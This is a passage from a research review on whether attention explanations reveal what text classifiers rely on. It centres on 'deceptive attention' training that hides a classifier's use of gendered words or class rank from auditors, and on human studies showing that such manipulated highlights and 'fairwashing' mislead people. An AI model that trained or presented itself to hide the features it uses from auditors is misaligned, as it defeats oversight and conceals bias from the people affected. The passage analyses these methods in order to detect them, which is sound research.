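The third uses recommendation letters for graduate programmes at a large public university in the United States, and the classifier predicts whether the university admitted the student. The impermissible tokens are the student's class rank and percentile, which appear at the end of each letter and make up 1.6% of the text.

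The table shows the results with the stronger penalty, again with accuracy first and attention mass second. For BERT, it uses the maximum version.

| Task and classifier | Without the listed words, accuracy | No penalty | $\lambda$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, embeddings | 66.8% | 100.0%, 99.2% | 99.2%, 0.8% |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100.0%, 96.8% | 100.0%, under 0.000001% |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100.0%, 99.7% | 99.8%, under 0.0001% |
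| Reviews, embeddings | 48.9% | 70.7%, 48.4% | 48.4%, 8.7% |
| Reviews, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9%, 77.7% | 61.0%, 0.07% |
| Reviews, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8%, 96.2% | 90.2%, under 0.001% |
| Letters, embeddings | 74.2% | 77.5%, 2.3% | 76.9%, 0.1% |
| Letters, BiLSTM | 74.7% | 77.5%, 4.9% | 74.2%, under 0.01% |
| Letters, BERT | 68.2% | 74.7%, 28.9% | 75.9%, under 0.01% |

In the gender task, the penalised BiLSTM almost certainly still used the pronouns. It labelled every test biography correctly with practically no attention on them, while the best classifier without pronouns was right 72.8% of the time. No plausible improvement in that baseline would close the 27-point gap.

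BERT's results on the film reviews are nearly as convincing. Its accuracy stayed above 90% even though the penalized layer placed almost no attention on the review, which was the only useful part of the text.

The other two classifiers failed on the reviews. With the stronger penalty, the embedding classifier's accuracy fell to 48.4%, no better than guessing, and its attention mass was still 8.7%. The weaker penalty lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points and reduced the attention mass only to 36.4%. The BiLSTM did learn to put little attention on the review, but its accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%. These losses all exceed the 2% that the checkpoint rule allows, so probably no checkpoint of either classifier met the rule.

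The reference letters are weaker evidence, partly because the listed words add less. The BiLSTM's accuracy was 74.7% without the listed words and 74.2% with the stronger penalty. That classifier may have stopped using the rank and percentile, in which case its low attention weights were accurate. The weaker penalty kept the BiLSTM's accuracy at 76.9%, but it lowered the attention mass on the listed words only from 4.9% to 3.9%, which is too small a drop to count as deception. BERT gives stronger evidence, because its accuracy was 75.9% with the stronger penalty and 68.2% without the listed words.

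Before any penalty, the embedding classifier for the letters put only 2.3% of its attention on the rank and percentile, yet removing them lowered its accuracy by 3.3 points. An auditor who dismissed everything that received less than, say, 5% of the attention would have missed them, even though nobody had manipulated this classifier.

Pruthi and colleagues also applied the penalty to networks that produce a sequence of words, such as a translation. The impermissible tokens were the input words that each output word corresponds to. When the task was to reverse a sequence, attention on the correct word fell from 94.1% to 0.01%, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.8%. Performance dropped more in translation between English and German. The stronger penalty lowered the attention mass from 20.7% to 1.2% and lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 24.4 to 20.7. A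 network with no attention scored 14.9.

### An objection to the altered objective

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* that the experiment cannot measure whether attention is faithful in the standard BiLSTM, which most of the debate concerns, because it changes the training objective and so describes a specially trained classifier.

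In the first version of their paper, Pruthi and colleagues wrote that their results do not rule out that attention offers insight into models trained in the usual way. They added that any such insight would depend on knowing the exact objective the developer used.

An auditor who receives a finished classifier and a set of highlighted biographies doesn't know whether the training objective contained an extra term to lower attention on gendered words, and a developer who wanted to hide something would not mention it. Because a classifier trained this way can look normal from the outside, the highlights alone can't show that a classifier ignores gendered words.

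The result contradicts Wiegreffe and Pinter's findings less than Madsen and colleagues suggest. Madsen and colleagues say that Wiegreffe and Pinter could not change the attention weights much without hurting performance, but several of Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries kept their scores with very different weights. Pruthi and colleagues considered the two sets of results broadly in agreement.

### The replication

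Habacker and colleagues, at the University of Amsterdam, repeated the experiments with the original code and averaged each result over five runs with different random starting values. They also wrote their own version of the BERT classifier, a more independent check than rerunning the original code. They could not repeat the recommendation letter task because the letters are private. They left out the original study's test with human participants because they thought its sample was too small for a repetition to add much.

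The main result held up. The table shows how many points more accurate the penalised classifiers were than classifiers without the listed words. The figures are for the weaker penalty and, for BERT, the mean version.

| Classifier | Occupation, original | Occupation, replication | Gender, original | Gender, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on embeddings | 2.4 | 2.9 | 32.6 | 28.9 |
| BiLSTM | 3.1 | 3.0 | 36.7 | 28.9 |
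| BERT | 2.2 | 1.5 | 27.1 | 17.6 |

The gaps for gender shrank because the baselines improved. Without pronouns, BERT identified gender with 82.3% accuracy in the replication, compared with 72.8% in the original study, and the team's own version of BERT reached 81.2%. Habacker and colleagues do not explain the difference. The two teams may have neutralised the pronouns differently or trained the baselines for different lengths of time. A gap of 17.6 points is still ample evidence of reliance on pronouns. But a baseline moved by almost ten points between two attempts at the same experiment, so a two-point gap in the occupation task calls for more caution than the original paper gave it.

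BERT's gap in the occupation task was the smallest in the replication, at 1.5 points. The anonymised BERT reached 95.8%, less than a point below the penalised BiLSTM's 96.6%. The BiLSTM's lead over its own baseline was 3.0 points, almost the same as before.

Attention mass varied more than accuracy did between the original study and the replication. In the occupation task, the BiLSTM trained with the weaker penalty put 0.08% of its attention on gendered words in the original study and 3.7% in the replication. The stronger penalty lowered this to 0.015%. Attention also varied in ordinary classifiers. The BERT head with the most attention on gendered words had 99.7% in the original study and 65.5% in the replication, although the classifiers' accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 points. An auditor trying to detect the penalty by comparing a classifier's attention with a standard value would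 therefore need to allow a wide margin.

The clearest failure was in the team's own version of BERT on the film reviews, where the stronger penalty lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 85.4% in the mean version and from 91.1% to 86.0% in the maximum version. The original code showed no such loss when they ran it, so Habacker and colleagues suspect that small differences in training settings caused the drop, but they did not confirm this. Even at 85.4%, the classifier was relying on the review, since the same network was right only 52.8% of the time without it.

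### Why the simpler classifiers failed on the reviews

Pruthi and colleagues had guessed that the embedding classifier and the BiLSTM lost accuracy on the reviews because they had too few parameters. Habacker and colleagues tested this by lengthening the word embeddings from 128 entries to 256 and then 512, but it did not help. With the stronger penalty, the embedding classifier's accuracy was 51.8%, 51.0% and 51.8% at the three sizes, while the BiLSTM's fell from 64.9% to 62.1% and then 57.3%.

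This is strong evidence against the guess for the embedding classifier. It is less conclusive for the BiLSTM, where information about the review has to pass through the hidden state. Habacker and colleagues describe lengthening the embeddings, not the hidden state, so the hidden state may still have been the bottleneck.

They explain this by saying that the penalty covers every word of the review and the Wikipedia sentence has no helpful words to use instead. In the other tasks, the penalty covers only a short list of words, so a classifier can find other helpful ones. That is probably part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason, because the Wikipedia sentence is just as useless to BERT, which kept its accuracy when they ran the original code.

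The embedding classifier faces a further obstacle because it gives a word the same attention score wherever the word occurs. It cannot reduce the attention on "the" or "film" in a review without also reducing it in the Wikipedia sentence. It would also have to enlarge the vectors of many opinion words, instead of those of about a dozen pronouns and titles. Hiding a short list of gendered words is therefore much easier than hiding most of a text.

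### Words that the list leaves out

Habacker and colleagues point out that the list for the occupation task omitted words such as "lesbian" and names such as "Mark". The penalty does not apply to these proxies, so a classifier can attend to them freely. An auditor who added up the attention on the listed words would miss that attention.

The omission also affects the anonymised baseline. The original script made the pronouns neutral, but any first name left in a biography could still reveal the person's gender, which in this dataset is almost enough to identify the occupation. The baseline's 93.3% may therefore depend substantially on gender. If so, the 3.1-point gap measures only what pronouns and titles add to the names and other clues, and the BiLSTM's total dependence on gender could be much larger.

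## Probes of how the hidden gender information reaches the prediction

The accuracy gaps show that the penalised classifiers still used gendered words, but not how the information reached the prediction when those words received little attention. Pruthi and colleagues investigated this mainly on the gender task, where the pronouns alone determine the label. They found two routes, and the design of their BERT experiment allows a third.

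### Setting the attention to zero

After training classifiers with the penalty, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention weights on the gendered pronouns to exactly zero. This removes the pronouns' own terms from the weighted sum but leaves the pronouns in the classifier's input. The BiLSTM still labeled more than 99% of the biographies correctly. The accuracy of the classifier with attention directly on the embeddings fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing because the two genders are equally common in this dataset.

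Before the test, the embedding classifier had put only 0.8% or 3.4% of its attention on the pronouns, depending on the strength of the penalty. Its entire advantage over guessing came from that small share. With the pronouns' weights at zero, it did worse than a classifier trained without pronouns, which reached 66.8% by using other words. The penalised classifier had probably learned little from those words, because it could predict nearly every label from the pronouns.

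In the BiLSTM, the gender information must have come from the vectors at other positions, where the recurrent network had carried it. Setting the attention weights on the pronouns to zero hardly changed this classifier, because it already put less than 0.000001% of its attention on them. Large vectors at the pronouns could hardly have made up for such small weights, since an LSTM keeps every entry of its hidden state between −1 and 1.

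Pruthi and colleagues report this test only for penalised classifiers. An ordinary BiLSTM also spreads information between positions, so the penalty may have just moved the attention to vectors that already contained the gender information. Pruthi and colleagues don't report the test for the occupation task. The BiLSTM has the same design there and puts very little attention on gendered words, so the gender information probably reaches its prediction in the same way.

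### Longer vectors in one classifier but not the other

Pruthi and colleagues also tracked the length of the pronouns' embeddings during training on the gender task. The embeddings grew considerably in the embedding classifier but not in the BiLSTM. They concluded that the embedding classifier offset the low attention weights with longer vectors, which the BiLSTM did not need to do.

The growth alone does not prove this, because some of it may have served only to lower the pronouns' attention scores. In the embedding classifier, the same vector determines both a word's attention score and its effect on the label. Training can lower the score by pushing the vector away from the query, which may also make the vector longer. To reduce the attention on pronouns from 99.2% to 0.8%, their scores have to fall by about 9.6 relative to other words' scores.

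The zeroing test is better evidence. Without the pronouns, the classifier mislabeled about half the biographies, so in those texts the pronouns had outweighed everything else. If the pronouns held 0.8% of the attention, their label scores must have been more than 120 times the average for the other words, ignoring the output layer's constant.

### Different random seeds, different routes

The route that information takes to the prediction can also depend on the random values training starts from. Pruthi and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in these values, on tasks such as copying or reversing a sequence of up to 32 symbols.

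Some networks moved their attention one or two positions away from the symbol needed for the output, where attention was penalised. A recurrent network read the input in both directions, so a neighbouring state could hold the same symbol. Other networks put all their attention on the first state. Attention then supplied the same vector at every step, so the weights did not show which symbol an output depended on.

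Networks of the second kind resemble networks with no attention but performed better. In preliminary experiments, a few still beat the no-attention networks after Pruthi and colleagues switched off the attention in them. Attention may therefore help a network learn even if the trained network does not need it.

The results also varied between runs. On the copying task with the stronger penalty, accuracy averaged 92.9% over five runs with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so at least one run must have scored below 84%. When Habacker and colleagues repeated the experiment, the average was 99.9% and the runs were almost identical.

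Attention can also vary widely without any penalty. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* compares 50 networks trained from different starting values to classify mathematical curves. Every pair gave the same answer on more than 98.8% of the test cases, but the ratio of attention on prime-numbered positions to attention on the others ranged from 2.1 to 50 across the networks.

Pruthi and colleagues did not compare the routes that gender information takes in occupation classifiers trained with different random seeds. If those routes also vary by seed, an inspection that exposes the route in one classifier could miss it after the developer retrains.

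### The route through BERT's earlier layers

In BERT, the mask that separated gendered from ordinary words was meant to block the route that the BiLSTM used. But [CLS] could still attend to "she" in every layer, and the penalty applied only to the last. [CLS] could therefore avoid the penalty simply by taking in the information from "she" in an earlier layer and retaining it.

It can keep the information because each layer of BERT adds its result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. With one head per layer, and leaving out the other processing steps, the final vector of [CLS] is:

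$$h_{\text{CLS}}^{(12)} \approx h_{\text{CLS}}^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \sum_t \alpha_t^{(\ell)}\, f^{(\ell)}\big(h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

Here $\alpha_t^{(\ell)}$ is the weight that [CLS] gives to position $t$ in layer $\ell$, and $f^{(\ell)}$ is that layer's transformation of the vector. The penalty lowers the weight on "she" only in the term for layer 12. The terms for the first eleven layers can still add information about "she" to the total, which the classifier uses.

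Neither team reports measuring this route, so it is an inference from the design. The main alternative is that "she" still acts through the last layer, despite an attention weight below 0.001%. To contribute as much as a word with all the attention, its transformed vector would have to be about 100,000 times as long as those of other words. Kobayashi and colleagues measured far smaller differences in vector length in ordinary BERT.

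The mask may also let gender information through. Habacker and colleagues describe applying it after the softmax, by multiplying the forbidden weights by zero. Suppose "practices" would give a weight of 0.50 to "she" in one text and 0.10 to "he" in another. After masking, its weights on ordinary words add up to 0.50 in the first text and 0.90 in the second. The vector at "practices" then depends on the pronoun, even though it receives nothing from the pronoun's vector. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 would prevent this, but neither team mentions doing so.

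Setting attention weights to zero could test the inference. If the information arrives through the earlier layers, zeroing the weights from [CLS] to the pronouns in layer 12 alone should barely affect accuracy on the gender task, while zeroing them in all 12 layers should lower it sharply.

The test has to act on the weights before BERT combines its heads' outputs. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an existing program for GPT-2 that was supposed to switch off one head but instead set part of the combined output to zero, which removed a mixture of contributions from all the heads.

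### Normal-looking attention in other models

A recent robotics experiment shows how a model's reliance on part of its input can change while its attention looks the same. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a robot-control model as it ran, so that its late layers reused some of the changes earlier layers made to the vectors. They wanted the robot's actions to depend more on the object it had to handle.

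To measure this dependence, they masked the object in the camera image and recorded how much a late-layer vector changed. The change rose from 5.6% of the vector's length to 8.7%. Masking background areas of similar size had a smaller effect, and gradients also showed that the object's pixels had become more important. But the attention maps looked much the same, and the share of attention on the object stayed close to its original level. These results come from one model on one set of simulated tasks, but the model had not been trained to hide anything.

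Weights over layers can mislead about importance, just as weights over words can. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) examines a network that uses softmax weights to combine the outputs of earlier layers. In one part of the network, removing the source with the largest average weight, 0.603, lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.25. Removing the original embeddings, which had less than half that weight, lowered it by 6.38.

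The vectors can also contain information that is hard to recover from attention. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests how well a model's internal values predict whether its answer is correct. The score is the chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Attention from all 32 layers scored 0.725, and a single hidden vector scored 0.956.

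Attention can still reveal a problem that nobody has tried to hide. In *AtPatch* (2026), an image classifier has a backdoor, so a small pattern in the image makes it give the label an attacker chose. That pattern received an average attention weight of 0.71. The ordinary classifiers in the gender task likewise put nearly all their attention on pronouns. High attention on "she" is therefore a good reason to investigate a classifier, but low attention isn't enough to conclude that the classifier ignores gendered words.

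### Which inspection reveals which route

The table shows which inspections should reveal each route. The entries for BERT assume that the inference about its earlier layers is correct.

| Route | Norm-weighted attention | Attention in all layers | Probing neighbouring words' vectors | Changing the words in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer vector (embedding classifier) | Yes | No, there is only one | No | Yes |
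| Neighbouring words' vectors (BiLSTM) | No | No, there is only one | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier layers (BERT with the mask) | Only if computed for every layer | Yes | No | Yes |

Norm-weighted attention would show that the pronouns matter in the embedding classifier, because their vectors are long. It would not work for the BiLSTM, because the pronouns' positions contribute almost nothing and the gender information reaches the prediction through the positions of other words.

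Checking attention in every layer should show how gender information reaches the prediction in the BERT classifiers that Pruthi and colleagues trained. However, a developer who wanted to deceive an auditor could extend the penalty to all 12 layers and leave out the mask. Information about "she" could then reach [CLS] through the vectors of non-gendered words. Brunner and colleagues found that BERT mixes information between words heavily even without a penalty.

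An auditor can inspect those vectors by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the pronoun from the vector at a word such as "practices". A probe trained on ordinary biographies might rely on proxies, so it is better to compare two versions of each text that differ only in the gendered words. If the vector at "practices" differs between the versions, information about those words has reached it. The prediction may not use that information, so the auditor also has to check whether the output changes.

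Changing the input can detect the gender information whichever route it takes, because every route begins with the gendered words. The auditor should change all the listed words together, since the classifier can use one in place of another. This test does not show which route the classifier uses, but it does not require access to the classifier's weights or vectors.

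## Studies of what people conclude from manipulated highlights

An auditor who receives only highlighted texts cannot swap words or inspect vectors, and has to judge the classifier by the highlights alone. Pruthi and colleagues tested what three graduate students would conclude in that position. The students were proficient in English and knew nothing about the research.

### Three students and three sets of highlights

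Each student read three sets of 50 biographies that a BiLSTM had labelled "physician" or "surgeon". The highlights in each set came from a different classifier: one with ordinary attention, one adversary of the kind Wiegreffe and Pinter built, and one that had gone through deceptive training. All three classifiers were about 96% accurate. The order of the sets varied between students.

The instructions said that the highlighted words were thought to be responsible for the prediction, and that darker shades meant more emphasis. For each biography, the students said whether they thought the person's gender had influenced the prediction. After each set, they rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (significantly).

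| Source of the highlights | Predictions where students suspected gender | Average trust in the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Deceptive training | 0% | 2.67 |

The students did not suspect either altered classifier of using gendered words, but only deceptive training produced highlights they believed. The adversary put nearly all its attention on a single uninformative word in most biographies, and all three students gave its highlights the lowest possible rating. Deceptive training lowers attention only on the gendered words, so the highlights stay on words that people expect to matter, such as "medicine".

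One published example describes a "Ms. X" who specialises in urological surgery, and the classifier labelled her a physician. Her specialty suggests a surgeon, so a reader who ignored the colours might have wondered whether "Ms." had changed the label. If this biography was in the deceptive set, none of the students suspected that it had.

### What three people can establish

The students agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.97 (1 is complete agreement and about 0 is chance agreement). Two split votes among the 150 highlighted texts would give this value. The students probably all followed the same rule of answering "yes" when a gendered word had a strong colour. If so, their 450 answers are closer to three independent observations, one per student, than to 450.

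Three readers are too few to rule out chance. Even if 63% of all readers would grow suspicious of the deceptive highlights, about one in twenty groups of three would include no suspicious readers. The three trust ratings add up to 9 for ordinary attention and 8 for deceptive training, a difference of only one point in total.

Habacker and colleagues chose not to repeat Pruthi and colleagues' study because its sample was small, but that is also a good reason to run a larger one. They describe the participants as people trained in machine learning, while Pruthi and colleagues say only that they were graduate students. Recruiters might respond differently from either group.

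Pruthi and colleagues conclude that the highlights deceived people into believing that the classifier ignored gender. That claim is stronger than the answers support, because students who chose "no" were saying that they had no reason to suspect that gender influenced the classifier.

Without a swap test, it is also unclear how many of the answers were wrong. Replacing "Ms." with "Mr." might not have changed the prediction for some biographies, in which case "no" was the right answer. The 66% for ordinary attention could likewise be too high or too low.

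No one read the biographies without highlights, so it is unclear whether the deceptive highlights reassured the students or only failed to alert them.

### Explanations that leave out race or gender

Larger studies support the main finding that people judge a classifier by whether they see a forbidden feature in its explanation. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier that predicts whether defendants released on bail will flee or commit another crime. It consists of if-then rules, some of which use race and gender.

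Researchers asked 41 law students whether they would trust a classifier enough to deploy it. Some students saw the classifier's actual rules. The others saw one of three simpler sets of rules, presented as explanations, which gave the same prediction as the classifier in 97% to 99% of cases.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the classifier |
|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 9.1% |
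| Explanation with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| Explanation with past jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender accounted for most of the increase in trust. Adding the two features the students considered most relevant may have raised trust further, but with only about ten people in each group, the rise from 70% to 88% could be due to chance. The most trusted explanation resembles deceptive highlighting, because it omits the forbidden features and shows sensible ones in their place. It could still match the classifier's predictions closely because other features correlate with race and gender.

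Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore the classifier through several explanations, including ones organised by race and gender. Only one trusted it. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people judge a classifier better when they can ask their own questions about it.

A study with 600 people used the same biographies as the occupation experiments. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) trained two simple classifiers to tell professors from teachers, one using only words that predict gender and the other only words related to the two jobs. They picked 14 biographies that both classifiers labeled the same way. The highlights came from LIME, a method that removes words from a text and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction.

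Participants who saw job-related words highlighted rated the classifier's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 on average, and those who saw gendered words highlighted rated it at 2.54. Both groups saw the same labels, including six errors that matched stereotypes: three female professors labelled "teacher" and three male teachers labelled "professor". The difference in ratings therefore came from the highlighted words, not from how the classifier treated men and women.

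Both sets of highlights were accurate, since each came from a classifier that used the highlighted words. However, a developer who can change the highlights without changing the predictions could get the higher rating dishonestly. Schoeffer and colleagues make this point, citing the work on deceptive attention, and call the practice "fairwashing".

The highlights also affected how often people rejected labels. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to reject a label when the highlights fell on gendered words, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a university summary of the study. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings rejected 52% of the labels on average, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest.

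Rejecting more labels didn't make participants more accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time without highlights, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Accepting every label would have made them right 57.1% of the time.

Participants' errors did fall on different people depending on the highlights. Without highlights, participants mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than they did male professors. Gendered highlights reduced this gap to 9.7 points, and job-related highlights widened it. Hiding gendered words could therefore lead a recruiter to leave more stereotyped errors uncorrected and to think better of the classifier.

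### Proxies and reassuring details

People may overlook a proxy even when an explanation shows it accurately. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), 350 people judged loan applicants with the help of a classifier biased against women. One version of the classifier used the applicant's gender, while the other used the applicant's university, with women's colleges serving as a proxy for gender.

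Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The chart helped them recognise unfairness when the feature was gender, but it had no significant effect when the feature was the university. In both versions, participants who saw the chart approved fewer women than those who did not, perhaps because the chart helped them rationalise the prediction.

Goyal and colleagues then told some participants that the classifier was biased and told them which universities were associated with women. These participants became more likely to call the proxy version unfair, but their decisions became fairer only if they also had the charts. An auditor looking for proxies in highlighted text needs similar background knowledge, and many proxies are less obvious than a women's college.

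The participants in this study heard nothing about fairness before their first round of decisions, whereas the three graduate students were asked to consider gender in every biography. This makes the students' failure to ever suspect the deceptive classifier more striking. Being asked repeatedly may also have made them quicker to suspect the ordinary classifier.

Accurate details about a classifier can also reassure people without telling them anything about bias. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a classifier that predicts who will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. It is 93.7% accurate, which is lower than the 94.8% accuracy of predicting that everyone will pass.

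One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the system. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and descriptions of similar candidates. The information was all correct, but none of it revealed the rule. The third group agreed with 82.6% of the predictions, compared with 69.5% in the other two.

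In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either other group. But the groups' ratings of gender bias did not differ significantly, and nobody fully worked out the rule. Highlighted biographies from a deceptively trained classifier are accurate in the same limited way, because they show weights the classifier really computed.

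The design of an explanation can change how much bias people see, even if the classifier stays the same. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 non-experts charts explaining loan decisions across a series of studies. When people understood a biased classifier better, they generally saw more bias in it and trusted it less.

Redesigning a chart to make the bias less noticeable raised trust by 0.19 standard deviations, although the classifier was just as biased as before. Making the classifier fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. A developer could therefore get part of that increase by changing only the chart. The charts showed features from a table, so these figures may not apply to highlighted text.

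### Comparing people's suspicions with measured bias

To check whether people's suspicions are correct, researchers need to know how biased each prediction is. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a small study of unmanipulated hate-speech classifiers. It used a swap test for race, replacing the words for one racial group with words for another and recording how much the predicted probability changed.

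Six annotators then looked at 48 comments with highlights from several explanation methods. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias and how easy the highlights were to interpret. Half the predictions came from BERT and half from the language model Qwen3-4B.

The table shows how closely the bias ratings followed the measured bias. Some methods show only how strongly a word affects the prediction, while others also show which label it makes more likely. Gradient times input multiplies a word's embedding by the gradient, and KernelSHAP estimates each word's contribution from many versions of the text with words removed.

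| Highlights | Correlation with measured bias | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.402 | 2.26 |
| Occlusion, strength only | 0.433 | 2.92 |
| Gradient times input, strength only | 0.123 | 3.18 |
| Occlusion, with direction | 0.342 | 2.78 |
| Gradient times input, with direction | −0.078 | 2.44 |
| KernelSHAP, with direction | 0.254 | 2.52 |

In the study by Wang and colleagues, attention was among the most useful methods for detecting bias, although annotators found it the hardest to interpret. The method they found easiest, gradient times input without direction, was of little use for this purpose. When the researchers counted only highlights that scored at least 3 for ease of interpretation, the correlation for attention fell from 0.402 to 0.138. An auditor therefore can't assume that readable highlights reveal bias.

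Showing which label a word favours seemed to make the annotators' task harder. The two occlusion methods use the same scores and differ only in whether they show direction, yet the correlation was higher for the method that doesn't show it. Four of the six annotators also said that highlights without direction helped them more.

With only 48 comments, these correlations are imprecise. If we treat the comments as the sample, a correlation of 0.402 is compatible with true values from about 0.13 to 0.62, so the study can't show whether attention or occlusion is better. Even if the true correlation is 0.402, the annotators' ratings account for only about 16% of the variation in measured bias.

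These results don't conflict with those from the three graduate students, because Wang and colleagues did not show their annotators any deceptively trained classifiers. A study that did, with a swap test on every text and many more participants, would measure how often people miss a classifier's real reliance on gendered words.

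## Comparisons of attention with other ways of detecting reliance

Wang and colleagues had annotators judge racial bias from highlighted comments, and also compared explanation methods without human readers. They checked whether each method gave identity words, such as "black" or "white", more importance when swapping those words had a larger effect. Attention did as well as occlusion on BERT but much worse on a language model. It also became much less useful after training had penalised the importance of identity words.

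### Scoring explanations against the swap test

The classifiers in this study label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Wang and colleagues trained BERT and a related network for the task, and asked three language models whether each comment was toxic. They chose comments that mention a race, gender or religion, and left out those with slurs, because a slur is a good reason to call a comment toxic.

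For each comment $x$, they measured the effect of a swap:

$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \Big|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G'|}\sum_{g' \in G'} f\big(x^{(g')}\big) \Big|$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's probability for the label it gave the original comment, $G'$ is the set of other groups, and $x^{(g')}$ is the same comment with the words for group $g'$ substituted. If the classifier gives a comment about black people a 0.80 probability of being toxic, and the same comment about white people a probability of 0.74, the effect is 6 percentage points. For race, the average effect was 3.17 points in BERT and 2.55 in the language model Qwen3-4B.

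They then applied 16 variants of common explanation methods, each of which scores every token, and kept the identity-word score with the largest absolute value. For each combination of group and predicted label, they calculated the correlation between this score and the swap effect, then averaged the absolute values of these correlations. Because this ignores the sign, even a useless method averages slightly above zero, at about 0.03 with a thousand comments in each combination.

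The table gives the results for race. A gradient has one number for each entry of a word's embedding, so it has to be reduced to a single score by taking its length or averaging its entries. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers to follow the indirect paths that information takes through the network.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
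| Attention rollout | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input, length | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Attention does well on BERT. Nobody had manipulated the classifier, and comments with more attention on identity words tended to have larger swap effects. With a correlation of 0.62, attention accounts for about 38% of the variation in those effects. On Qwen3-4B, it accounts for about 2%, and the best gradient methods account for only about 10%.

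Averaging a gradient's entries works badly because positive and negative entries cancel. Wang and colleagues add that such scores depend on correctly identifying the direction of a word's influence, while attention weights and gradient lengths do not.

Confidence may explain some of the gradients' advantage on the language model. If $p$ is the probability of a label and $z$ the score behind it, then:

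$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

The gradient of the probability, and roughly any small swap effect, scales with $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.50 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Both measures are therefore small when a model is nearly certain, whichever words it uses. Attention weights have no such factor, because they add up to 1 however certain the model is. Gradients may thus partly be detecting uncertain predictions rather than predictions that depend on race in particular. Wang and colleagues got their best results without rescaling the scores, which fits this explanation.

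Gradients were still a useful filter. Wang and colleagues flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's predictions with the largest gradients on identity words, and the average swap effect was 5.02 points in that half and 0.09 in the other. Asking the model whether bias had influenced its answers was far less useful. It reported bias in 86 of 4,000 cases, and the swap effect in those cases was smaller than in the rest.

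An auditor who relied on standard tests of faithfulness would not have chosen the best method. One such test masks the words that a method ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. On BERT, DecompX did best on this test, with a score of 16.08, but its correlation with the swap effects was 0.40. Occlusion with absolute values had the highest correlation, 0.66, but scored only 0.79 on the test. The masking test covers every word in the text, whereas an auditor is interested in a few particular words.

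### Deleting a word and replacing it

Occlusion and the swap test both change the text and record what happens to the output, but occlusion replaces "she" with a gap, while the swap test replaces it with "he". The table shows two invented classifiers for which the tests give opposite results.

| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of surgeon with "she" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability of surgeon with the pronoun masked | 0.80 | 0.60 |
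| Probability of surgeon with "he" | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Effect of masking "she" | 0.20 | 0 |
| Effect of swapping "she" for "he" | 0 | 0.20 |

Classifier C responds to whether a pronoun is present but treats men and women alike. Classifier D favours men, but masking the pronoun in a woman's biography doesn't change its output because it treats "she" like a missing word. Occlusion would reveal this bias only in men's biographies, which an auditor worried about bias against women might not check.

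Occlusion usually masks one token at a time, so it can miss a word's effect when a text repeats pronouns. A swap test avoids this problem by replacing all the listed words together. In Wang and colleagues' results, the best form of occlusion accounted for only about 44% of the variation in BERT's swap effects.

Occlusion also takes longer, since it needs a separate run of the classifier for every token. On Qwen3-4B it took 4.2 seconds per comment, compared with 0.11 for attention and 0.24 for gradients. Swapping between two groups needs only one extra run, so an auditor who can run the classifier on altered texts has little reason to estimate the effect of a swap from occlusion.

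### Penalising the importance of identity words

Wang and colleagues also used explanations during training to reduce bias. They added a penalty to the task loss:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{debias}}$$

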